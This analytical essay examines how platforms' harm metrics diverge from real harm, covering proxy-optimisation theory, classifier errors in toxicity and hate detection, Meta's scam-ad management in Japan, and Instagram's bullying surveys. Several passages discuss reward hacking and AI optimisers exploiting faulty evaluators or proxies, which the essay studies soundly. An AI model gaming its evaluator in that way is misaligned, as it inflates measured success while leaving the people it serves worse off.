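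None of these results shows optimisation leaving users worse off than no optimisation would. That can happen only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the most extreme errors, and the expected true value falls without limit as the company optimises. This is a reasonable worry about engagement, because the posts that attract far more attention than they deserve may also be the nastiest. Thinner tails are also not always safer when the error depends on the goal. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner.

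El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender. The user's preferences drift towards whatever the system has already shown, and the measure underestimates this drift by giving the user's original taste ten times too much weight. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available version had a true score of 56,539.

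The formula for satisfaction accounts for much of the size of that collapse. A perfect match between post and preference scores 100,000 points, more than the best version earned in all 100 rounds, so even a tiny mismatch greatly lowers the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

The error in a classifier score can be heavy-tailed even though the score cannot go above 1, because the harm a post does has no upper limit. If a post that drives someone to self-harm scores 0.05, the gap between measured and true harm is enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar point about measures in general: when the goal has extreme values and the measure does not, the error has extreme values too.

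Researchers therefore have to measure the shape of the error distribution. Kwa and colleagues tried this for reward models, which score the answers of AI chatbots during training. One such model's scores on 16,000 generated texts were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. The result shows that heavy tails are not inevitable, but it is only weak evidence about scores for harm in a feed.

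### Harm to whatever the metric leaves out

A metric can also fail even when its measurements contain no noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies metrics that measure some things perfectly and leave others out.

The model describes the world by L attributes, all of which people value. The proxy covers only J of them, with J < L. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible. Every attribute uses some of the same limited resource, so once it runs out, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

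In their recommender example there are four attributes: advertising revenue (R), engagement quality (Q), content diversity (D) and community wellbeing (W). True utility is simply R + Q + D + W. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents as

R² + Q² + D² + W² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing extremely hard, so the designers optimise R + Q. The feed begins in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and wellbeing. With invented starting values that fit the constraint, one possible path looks like this:

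| | R | Q | D | W | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises all the way. True utility rises to its highest possible value and then falls below its starting point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles anywhere, every unmeasured attribute ends at its minimum. As long as an unmeasured attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a measured one, which improves the proxy. The process therefore can't settle until every unmeasured attribute has reached its minimum.

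This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level the unmeasured attributes can reach may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can reach any chosen size. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of possible states with at least that utility must be closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one unmeasured attribute can fall low enough to cause a loss of that size. When both hold, neither a better algorithm nor a different choice of measured attributes prevents the loss, as long as the metric stays fixed and omits at least one attribute.

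In the recommender example, the damage is limited because the formula squares every attribute. Pushing wellbeing below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the optimiser stops at zero and utility never drops below 14.1. Damage can grow without limit only if making some attribute worse keeps freeing resources for the metric. Attention might work like this for a while, if a user who gives up sleep or friends has more hours for the app, but the hours gained are limited because a day has only 24.

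In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer restated the theorem as roughly the claim that an optimal agent will perform arbitrarily poorly if an arbitrarily poor region exists. That is a little unkind, since it leaves out the theorem's explanation of why the optimiser would go there. But it correctly emphasises the assumptions, and the meta-review also mentions doubts about how far the results apply to real settings.

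### When optimising a proxy still helps

The model assumes that measured and unmeasured attributes eventually compete, but a bad feed may have a lot of room to improve before they do. Suppose all four attributes start at 3, for a total of 12, because scams and duplicate posts are wasting everyone's attention. Optimising revenue and engagement quality to the limit would still end at 14.1, which is better than the start by the designers' own formula. But wellbeing would fall to zero, so users who care mainly about wellbeing would consider the result worse.

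If the designers could also hold diversity and wellbeing at 3 while they optimised, the total would reach 18.8, close to the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if unmeasured attributes stay constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But it is difficult to hold an attribute constant when nobody can measure it.

Economists have studied the same problem in workplaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain that an employer may sensibly pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist, because rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the others. The size of this effect depends on how the tasks interact. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier.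 Checking for nudity and checking for bullying are substitutes when they compete for reviewers' hours, but software that recognises copies of a known photo helps with both.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI systems and proves that an optimised agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluators do not measure. The paper calls this result inevitable, but "too little" is relative to the ideal, so the effort need not be lower than it was before.

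Suppose a team has 100 hours to divide between reducing nudity, which the company measures, and reducing bullying, which it does not. Both matter equally, and the benefit from each is the square root of the hours spent on it. An ideal team would spend 50 hours on each, for a total benefit of 14.1. If the metric leads the team to give bullying half its proper weight, it will spend 80 hours on nudity and 20 on bullying, for a total of 13.4. That is about 5% less, but users are still far better off than if the team had done nothing. Wang and Huang add that the distortion shrinks when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

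Creators who respond to a metric can leave users worse off. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations on a platform that ranks by engagement. Creators can invest in quality, which users like, or in tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike but which raise engagement with less effort. Users leave if a post is not worth their time, so creators add tricks up to that point, and they add quality partly so that users will tolerate more tricks. Quality and tricks therefore rise together. In some cases users end up worse off than if the platform had recommended acceptable posts at random, because random recommendations give creators no reason to use tricks.

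In the model, enforcement that makes tricks harder can also, surprisingly, lower the average quality of what users see. Immorlica and colleagues show that these outcomes are possible under certain assumptions about effort and preferences, but they do not show that engagement ranking generally does worse than random choice.

Optimising an imperfect metric does not always lead to harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simple agents on imperfect proxies for the true reward in thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids with a goal in one corner. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. This percentage depends on which environments and rewards the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate for social media.

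Stopping early can also preserve the benefit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable optimiser of an imperfect proxy ends in catastrophe. It also proves that a suitable proxy can improve on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a rule for deciding what to optimise and for how long. For each attribute, they calculate how much utility an extra unit of the shared resource would add. At the start of the four-attribute example, this figure is seven times as high for revenue and engagement quality as for diversity and wellbeing. The designers' choice of metric is therefore correct at first, and small, efficient steps in that direction are guaranteed to help. When all four attributes reach 5, the figures are equal, and the designers should stop or change the metric.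 But the proxy rises smoothly through that point, from 2 to 14.1, so the designers could detect the problem only from a fall in diversity and wellbeing, which they had decided were too hard to measure.

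## What evidence shows scores improving while harm remains?

To show that someone has gamed a score, researchers need a second measure of the same harm, one that nobody was trying to improve. This is usually a fresh sample judged by people. If the score improves but the human judgements do not, the improvement was gaming. If both improve, users are better off, even if the score overstates the gain. Finding that a classifier was wrong from the start shows only that gaming would be possible.

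Platforms seldom publish both classifier scores and measures of the remaining harm. Language-model researchers can collect both, because they can optimise a model as hard as they like and then ask people to read its output.

### Language models optimised against a toxicity classifier

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tried to lower a language model's scores on Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and only continued the text it was given.

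The researchers combined three methods. They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, and the strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. They used a second classifier to check up to four continuations and keep the first acceptable one. They used a third classifier to steer the model away from toxic language as it generated text.

Researchers generated 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with Perspective. Before the changes, at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 87% of toxic prompts, compared with 8% afterwards. For harmless prompts, the share fell from 44% to 1%.

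Human raters then judged 300 continuations from each version they compared. Their toxicity ratings also fell, roughly in line with Perspective's, so much of the improvement was real. But after strong detoxification, the raters considered most of the continuations that Perspective rated as very likely to be toxic harmless. In the most strictly filtered model, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

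Much of this is the same effect that inflates prevalence figures. Once toxic texts are rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags even if the classifier is no worse than before. When they do, lowering the score further mostly removes harmless text.

Detoxification also made models worse in ways that the toxicity score did not measure. The most strictly filtered model predicted ordinary text about as badly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering reduced performance most on text about women and ethnic minorities, and on tweets in African-American English.

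In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined these side effects more closely. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One method doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in what the study calls White-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, increasing the strength raised perplexity on African-American English from about three times that on White-aligned English to almost 400 times.

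Crowdworkers agreed that all four methods made the model less toxic, but they also found that its output was off topic more often, especially when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it attacks, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. Some of the damage probably occurred because the researchers detoxified the models using website comments and tested them on tweets.

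Both studies found that models really did become less toxic, but in a way that harmed people whose language the classifier misjudged. This is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts for anything a metric leaves out.

*UniDetox* (2025) fine-tunes models on text generated by GPT-2 XL and reports that this text also detoxified three larger models from other developers. That makes it less likely that the method exploits one model's quirks, but it could still exploit those of the classifier that does the scoring. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising against a faulty evaluator: retraining the model, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. Choosing the best of four outputs can exploit only the mistakes among those four, whereas retraining can make a once-rare mistake common. However, Wahi shows that how far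 a system has moved from its original behaviour does not by itself determine which method is most vulnerable. The analysis is theoretical and does not estimate how often deployed systems fail this way.

### What hate speech classifiers get wrong

Classifiers also make systematic mistakes when nobody is optimising against them. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate at non-governmental organisations, then wrote 3,728 short sentences for 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, and the other eleven cover harmless sentences that look similar, such as "No Muslim deserves to die." They kept only sentences for which at least four out of five annotators agreed with the intended label.

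They tested two commercial moderation tools, SiftNinja and Perspective, using Perspective's score for attacks on identity. The table shows the percentage of sentences each classified correctly.

| | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that dehumanise a group | 99 | 10 |
| Hate with altered spelling (five tests) | 68–89 | 0–23 |
| Positive statements about a group | 54 | 100 |
| Posts that quote hate to condemn it | 16 | 80 |
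| Denials of a hateful statement | 4 | 96 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 28 | 19 |
| All hateful sentences | 90 | 9 |
| All harmless sentences | 48 | 87 |

SiftNinja labeled nearly everything harmless. Perspective detected most of the hate but seemed to flag hateful phrases even when the writer was rejecting them. Two academic classifiers that the researchers trained on tweets also misclassified most of the condemnations and denials.

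These results show classifier error, not gaming. They are not error rates for an ordinary feed, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences. But they suggest how a company might mistake a lower score for less hate. If it demoted every post that Perspective flagged, it would hide most replies objecting to hate, and its average hate score would fall partly for that reason. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites HateCheck as evidence that platforms could plausibly game an audit.

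Classifiers have changed a great deal since Röttger and colleagues ran these tests in late 2020 and early 2021. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) describes OpenAI's moderation tool as the best performer on HateModerate, a benchmark that includes HateCheck. The tests have also expanded, with *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covering ten languages and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extending the approach to Southeast Asia.

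A high score on a public test can be misleading. Röttger and colleagues suggested that developers train their models on extra examples resembling the tests the models had failed. This might fix the underlying weakness or mainly teach the model to handle that sort of test sentence. They warned that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

Classifiers can also make more errors on new kinds of writing. *HateBench* (2025) tested detectors on AI-generated text and found that Perspective's F1 score was 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.62 on text from the newer GPT-4. Much of the drop came from false positives. Perspective correctly classified 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples but only 46% of GPT-4's, which contained much more profanity. If users started writing posts with the newer model, a platform that relied on this classifier could report a rise in hate speech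 that had not happened.

### People who change what they post

HateCheck's spelling tests show roughly how much detection falls when people disguise hateful words. Perspective caught about 98% of the sentences in three tests of plainly worded abuse and about 76% in five tests with altered spelling. If people altered the spelling in 1,000 plainly worded abusive posts, Perspective would flag about 764 of them instead of 976, a 22% drop, while readers would see just as much hate as before.

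That calculation assumes the switch happens. The interviews and tests do not measure how many users alter their spelling to avoid enforcement and how many type badly. Coded language also varies by place and medium. *Multilingual HateCheck* had to adapt its spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) treated hate expressed with emoji as a separate problem.

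There is better evidence that people game engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises public evidence and a workshop with experts from seven platforms. It cites a 2019 Facebook finding that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the platform's most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement. The likes and comments were real, but they were poor evidence that these pages connected people with a community.

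### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" by ranking posts higher if they were likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. Conversation was a reasonable proxy for meaningful interaction because people often comment on things they care about, but they also comment on things that make them furious.

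According to Cunningham and colleagues, leaked internal Facebook analyses found that political and health posts with high engagement tended to be low quality. In 2020, the company compared posts' reach with survey answers and found that users were more likely to call the most widely seen posts "bad for the world" than the average post. In 2021, it stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed.

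The survey result is valuable because it measures engagement against a separate human judgement. However, it compares popular posts with less popular ones at one point in time, so it does not show that the 2018 change made feeds worse. To show that, Facebook would have needed to keep a holdout group on the old ranking and survey both groups.

Simply abandoning engagement ranking can make some things worse. When researchers gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the usual ranking also included quality scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

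Two longer experiments show how misleading engagement can be over short periods. Facebook removed several quality terms, including one that penalised clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube did the opposite and lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

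Platforms typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A team that judged by engagement alone might therefore have chosen the ranking that drove users away. But these experiments did not measure harm, and a feed can be bad for people who keep using it.

### What platforms lose by hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured the short-term cost of a less toxic feed without needing the platforms' cooperation. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks in 2022, the extension hid posts and comments from a random group of them if a classifier gave the text a toxicity score above 0.3. (A summary by one of the researchers,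 ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), gives the threshold as 0.2.)

The extension hid about 7% of what these users would have seen. They spent 9% less time on Facebook (1.3 minutes a day) and saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit. Facebook would therefore lose usage and ad views by cleaning up its feed, while its competitors would gain some of its users' time.

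The average toxicity score of what users saw fell by 73%, but this probably overstates the intervention's effect, since the same classifier determined what was hidden and measured the result. The fall in engagement is better evidence that users' experience changed, because it does not depend on the classifier.

Users' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though the extension did not hide anything they wrote. This may be a real benefit, but the study measured it with a toxicity classifier too.

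To test whether people enjoyed toxic posts or just found them hard to ignore, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers then asked them how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. Participants seemed to want more money for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, although the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount, and participants found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. Engagement rose with toxicity in general, but how much users minded it seemed to depend on the kind of toxicity.

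Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, found a similar trade-off in a much larger experiment on 8 million users of an Indian platform like TikTok. Replacing the usual ranking with randomly chosen posts cut average exposure to toxic posts by 27% and usage by 35%. But exposure rose among people who had previously seen the least toxic content. They saw three more toxic posts than the ten seen by similar users with the usual feed.

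Both experiments show that platforms have an incentive to tolerate toxic posts, but not that any company deliberately did so. The incentive may depend on how a company reduces toxic content. Northwestern University (2026) reported a two-month experiment with a feed that demoted extremely frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive dialogue. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much. This looks like a real improvement, because the researchers asked users about their experience every week instead of relying on a toxicity score alone.

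### Scam advertisements and Meta's targets

The best-documented case of a company making its performance look better concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents for a series of articles, which are reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff knew that Japanese regulators judged the scam problem by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements.

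Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched when looking for scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. One document called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. According to another, staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements in the last week of the effort, and none in its last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator publicly praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rules that Meta feared.

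Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because the company had deleted the advertisements from its platforms and not just from the search results. That is a fair point, since the deletions protected anyone who would otherwise have clicked on one. But by running the same searches as the regulators and deleting what it found, Meta made those searches a poor measure of scams elsewhere on the platform. If the searches could find 1,000 out of 50,000 scam advertisements and Meta deleted all 1,000, the regulators would see a fall of 100% when the true fall was 2%. Reuters does not report how many scams remained in Japan, so the real gap is unknown. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

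Meta has also pointed to user reports of scam advertisements, which it said had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users had given up reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that each week users filed about 100,000 valid reports of fraudulent messages, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The company hoped to reduce this to no more than 75%. These reports concerned messages, not advertisements, so they do not disprove Meta's claim, but they are a good reason to want a measure that does not depend on users continuing to report scams.

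A count of rule violations would also have missed much of the problem. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, according to a Meta presentation, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

According to the same documents, a team focused on advertisers in China cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue there in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. According to a document from early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, although Stone said this was not a hard limit.

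Taiwan forced Meta to verify advertisers, which was a real improvement for people there. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it, according to a Reuters article reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). Taiwan's government credited its wider set of measures with cutting investment scam advertisements by 96%.

But many scammers advertised in several countries at once. When Meta blocked their advertisements in Taiwan, its system showed those advertisements more often to people elsewhere, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. According to an internal document from March 2025, the harm would move in the same way. Taiwan's regulators could correctly measure a fall in scam advertisements at home without seeing that their success had exposed users abroad to more scams.

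## Why did Meta's figures and Instagram users' reports differ so widely?

Meta also measured harm on Instagram by asking users what had happened to them, a method that did not depend on its classifiers or its rules. Their answers looked far worse than the statistics it published. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, by Meta executives Davis and Bhattacharyya, reported that bullying and harassment accounted for 0.05% to 0.06% of content views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. This was the first such figure the company had published. In an internal Instagram survey that summer, about 12% of 13- to 15-year-olds said that someone had bullied them on the app in the past week.

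The second number is about 200 times the first, but the first is a share of views and the second a share of people, and a tiny share of views can be spread across many people. This difference could explain all of the gap for people who see someone else being bullied, but it explains much less of the gap for people who are bullied themselves.

### TRIPS and BEEF

Meta regularly surveyed Facebook and Instagram users through the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS). For each problem, such as nudity or bullying, researchers estimated how many people had come across it in the past seven days, how many had heard about it from friends or the news, and how bad the experience had been. An internal guide to the survey appears in Arturo Béjar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), a collection of records from his time as a consultant at Instagram. According to the guide,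 prevalence is based on the company's definition of a problem, while TRIPS is based on the user's.

People could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". The middle option was meant to reduce over-reporting. Without it, someone who had a bad experience last month might have said yes to a question about last week, just to mention it.

In 2021, Instagram's wellbeing staff ran a survey based on their Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). It was broader than TRIPS, which concentrated on experiences that resembled policy violations. The staff wanted to cover everything that spoiled people's time on the app, so they drew up a list of 22 issues from sources such as user reports, interviews and app store reviews. The slides, Instagram's *Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) Survey* (2024), became public as a court exhibit.

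Each respondent answered questions about five of the 22 issues, chosen at random, with the same three answer options as in TRIPS. If someone had experienced any of the five in the past week, the system picked one of those and asked where on Instagram it had happened, how often, who was responsible and what the person had done about it.

51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. This doesn't mean that half of Instagram's users suffer harm every week, because the list includes seeing too many advertisements, the app freezing or crashing, and feeling that not enough people see one's posts. The figure counts a user whose app crashed the same as one who received a threat. When the researchers ranked the issues by how many people had experienced them and how often, excessive advertising came first and seeing someone else being bullied came second.

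On the other hand, nobody answered questions about all 22 issues. If the issues were equally common and independent of one another, 51.6% for five issues would imply about 96% for all 22. The true figure would be lower because bad experiences tend to happen to the same people, but it would still be above 51.6%.

### The figures for teenagers

In October 2021, Béjar emailed some of the survey's results to Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been the target of bullying in the past week. Béjar later explained that this figure and two others in the email were unadjusted. They were percentages of the teenagers who had reported at least one issue, not of all teenagers surveyed.

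The 21.8% figure can be roughly corrected because the slides show that 54.1% of respondents aged 13 to 15 reported at least one issue. In a group of 1,000, that would be 541 teenagers, and 21.8% of 541 is 118, or about 12% of the whole group.

| Experience in the past week, ages 13–15 | Figure in the email | Estimated share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Was the target of bullying | 21.8% | 12% |
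| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | 39.4% | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |

The correction is approximate because respondents got different sets of five questions, but it fits the slides' breakdown by sex. In this age group, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls said they had been bullied, and 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls said they had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts.

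Age was the survey's last question, and only 67.5% of respondents reached it. Respondents who reported a bad experience had to answer extra questions first, so more of them may have quit before giving their age, which would make the rates for teenagers too low. The survey is also five years old, and independent researchers have since run their own surveys.

### What half a year of safety work changed

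BEEF also included an experiment. Instagram had kept a random holdout group from receiving the changes its wellbeing teams made in the first half of 2021. It surveyed both this group and people using the normal version of the app, which the slides call production. The researchers aimed for a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. They asked only the production group about issues that no team had been working on.

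The production group differed significantly on three issues. Fewer people had seen violent, bloody or disturbing images that bothered them, fewer had found it difficult to post a picture or video, and more had concerns about how Instagram might use their data. Instagram reports no other significant difference, and the results were the same after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

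Six months of work had therefore produced one detectable improvement in what most people would call safety. This is disappointing, but it does not show that the work was useless. Both groups already had every protection Instagram introduced before 2021. An improvement of half a percentage point would also have been too small to detect reliably, though it would have affected millions of Instagram users.

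Some protections would also have helped both groups. For example, Davis and Bhattacharyya report that when Instagram warned users that their comment might be bullying, they edited or deleted it about half the time. If a user in the production group deletes an insult, the intended target benefits even if she is in the holdout group. A comparison of the two groups would not show that benefit.

Even so, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of safety work than a trend in prevalence. Davis and Bhattacharyya point out that the prevalence of hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11%, when Meta first published it, to 0.03%. That may have been a real achievement, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the fall was due to enforcement. The BEEF researchers gave the lack of a control group in their other data as a reason for surveying the holdout.

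### How a small share of views reaches many people

Suppose that a proportion p of views are of violating posts, and that someone sees n posts in a week. If the views are independent, the chance of seeing at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.05% of the posts people view are violating and each user views 1,000 posts a week, users would see an average of half a violating post a week, but 39% of them would see at least one.

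The assumption of independence is unrealistic, however. Someone whose classmates are feuding may see a dozen cruel posts in a week when most people see none. The last column of the table shows what happens if views of violating posts come in batches of ten.

| Posts seen in a week | Chance of seeing a violation if views are independent | Chance if violations come in batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
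| 500 | 22% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 78% | 14% |

In the BEEF survey, the share of respondents who had seen someone else being bullied ranged from 10.6% among those aged 45 and over to 31.1% among those aged 22 to 26. A prevalence of 0.05% could produce either figure, so the survey and the enforcement report may not contradict each other about how many people witness bullying.

The number of targets is harder to explain this way. A post that mocks one person may have many viewers, only one of whom is the target. If targets accounted for one in 20 views of bullying posts, about 2.5% of people who see 1,000 posts a week would see a post that bullies them that week. For that share to reach 12%, the proportion of younger teenagers who said they had been bullied, targets would have to account for about a quarter of the views.

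That is possible. If someone leaves a nasty comment under a photo with a small audience, the person who posted the photo may be one of the few people to read it. Teenagers may also see more posts than other users, and worse ones. In a 2023 presentation cited in New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Meta acknowledged that teenagers "have worse integrity experiences than adults". The published prevalence is an average over users of all ages. But more likely, the published figure left out much of what the teenagers were describing.

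### What the published figure left out

The survey defined bullying much more broadly than Meta did. Respondents could say yes if anyone had insulted or disrespected them, contacted them inappropriately, damaged their reputation, threatened them or left them out, though leaving a classmate out of a group chat, for example, doesn't break Meta's rules. Meta's figure also excluded cases like the photo of the girl asleep on the bus, which reviewers could not judge without context.

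Meta can also count something as a violation when the users involved don't find it harmful. Davis and Bhattacharyya give the example of a woman who writes "hi slut" on a close friend's profile. Meta bans the word in this context regardless of intent, so the greeting could count as a violation even if both friends found it funny.

Older Facebook data suggest that teenagers' complaints rarely fit the platform's rules. In late 2012, Facebook and Yale researchers tested a new way for 13- and 14-year-olds to flag photos. According to their slides, which Béjar included in his collection, teenagers used it about 720,000 times. In 71% of cases, they only wanted to untag themselves or deal with spam. In about 16%, they wanted the photo removed, and the system asked why. In 71% of these removal requests, they chose "I just don't like it", and in 16% they chose an option saying that the photo was harmful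 and might affect their reputation. In only 13% did they say that it should not be on Facebook.

Many of the photos that teenagers disliked were merely unflattering, so a company need not treat every complaint as harm. But Facebook's own research from 2018 found that users rated borderline posts, which came close to breaking a rule, just as harmful as posts that broke one.

Private messages are another large omission from Meta's figures. In the BEEF survey, 68.6% of people who had received an unwanted sexual advance said it happened in a direct message or chat, and 93.8% said it came from someone they did not know. Meta could have removed every sexual comment from public posts without affecting most of the advances that people reported.

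Prevalence also leaves out harm that comes from recommending one user to another rather than from a post. In June 2019, Meta assessed inappropriate contact with children on Instagram and found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Even if the teenagers had posted only holiday photos, showing their accounts to these adults would have been dangerous, but it would not have added any violating views.

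The remaining explanations are mistakes by Meta and mistakes by users. If a classifier misses a harmful post, more people see it, but this does not by itself distort measured prevalence, because Meta has people judge a separate sample of views. Measured prevalence is too low when these reviewers miss violations. If they recognised only half, a measured prevalence of 0.05% would mean a true prevalence of 0.1%, and the chance of seeing at least one violation in 1,000 independent views would rise from 39% to 63%. An error of that size is plausible, since changes to labelling later raised Instagram's nudity figure by about half in one quarter.

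Survey respondents may misremember when something happened, click the wrong answer or treat an obvious joke as an insult. People with a grievance may also be more likely to respond. But if 2% of the teenagers who hadn't been bullied said yes by mistake, the total would rise by only about two percentage points, so the error rate would have to be much higher to explain most of the 12%. The survey may also have missed some of the worst cases, because teenagers who had stopped using Instagram to escape bullying would not have taken it.

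Of these causes, policy scope probably matters most for bullying, and private messages probably matter most for sexual advances. To estimate each cause's share of the gap more exactly, Meta would have to know how many of the posts behind people's bad experiences broke a rule.

### Béjar's explanation and Meta's reply

Béjar told Zuckerberg in his email that the company did not know this. He had been a director of engineering at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant on wellbeing at Instagram. He praised the company's work on reducing prevalence, but asked "what if policy based solutions only cover a single digit percentage" of what was harming people. Reporters and campaigners could easily mistake this question for a finding.

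Béjar's example was his 16-year-old daughter, who had posted on Instagram about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen". It upset her deeply but came nowhere near violating Meta's policy. She could delete the comment or block the man who wrote it, but he could then write the same thing to someone else. Béjar wanted Instagram to ask people what had happened to them, and to tell users when they had hurt someone, starting with a gentle message in case they hadn't meant to. He did not think more rules or reviewers would solve the problem.

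The email also estimated that about 1% of bad experiences led to a report and that moderators removed the content in about 2% of those cases, or one bad experience in 5,000. This figure exaggerates how badly reporting worked, because bad experiences included crashes and excessive advertisements, which users wouldn't be expected to report as abuse. But answers to the survey's follow-up questions support the general point that reporting worked badly. After a bad experience, people most often blocked or muted the account responsible, and next most often closed Instagram. People who had been bullied were among those who felt least supported by the company.

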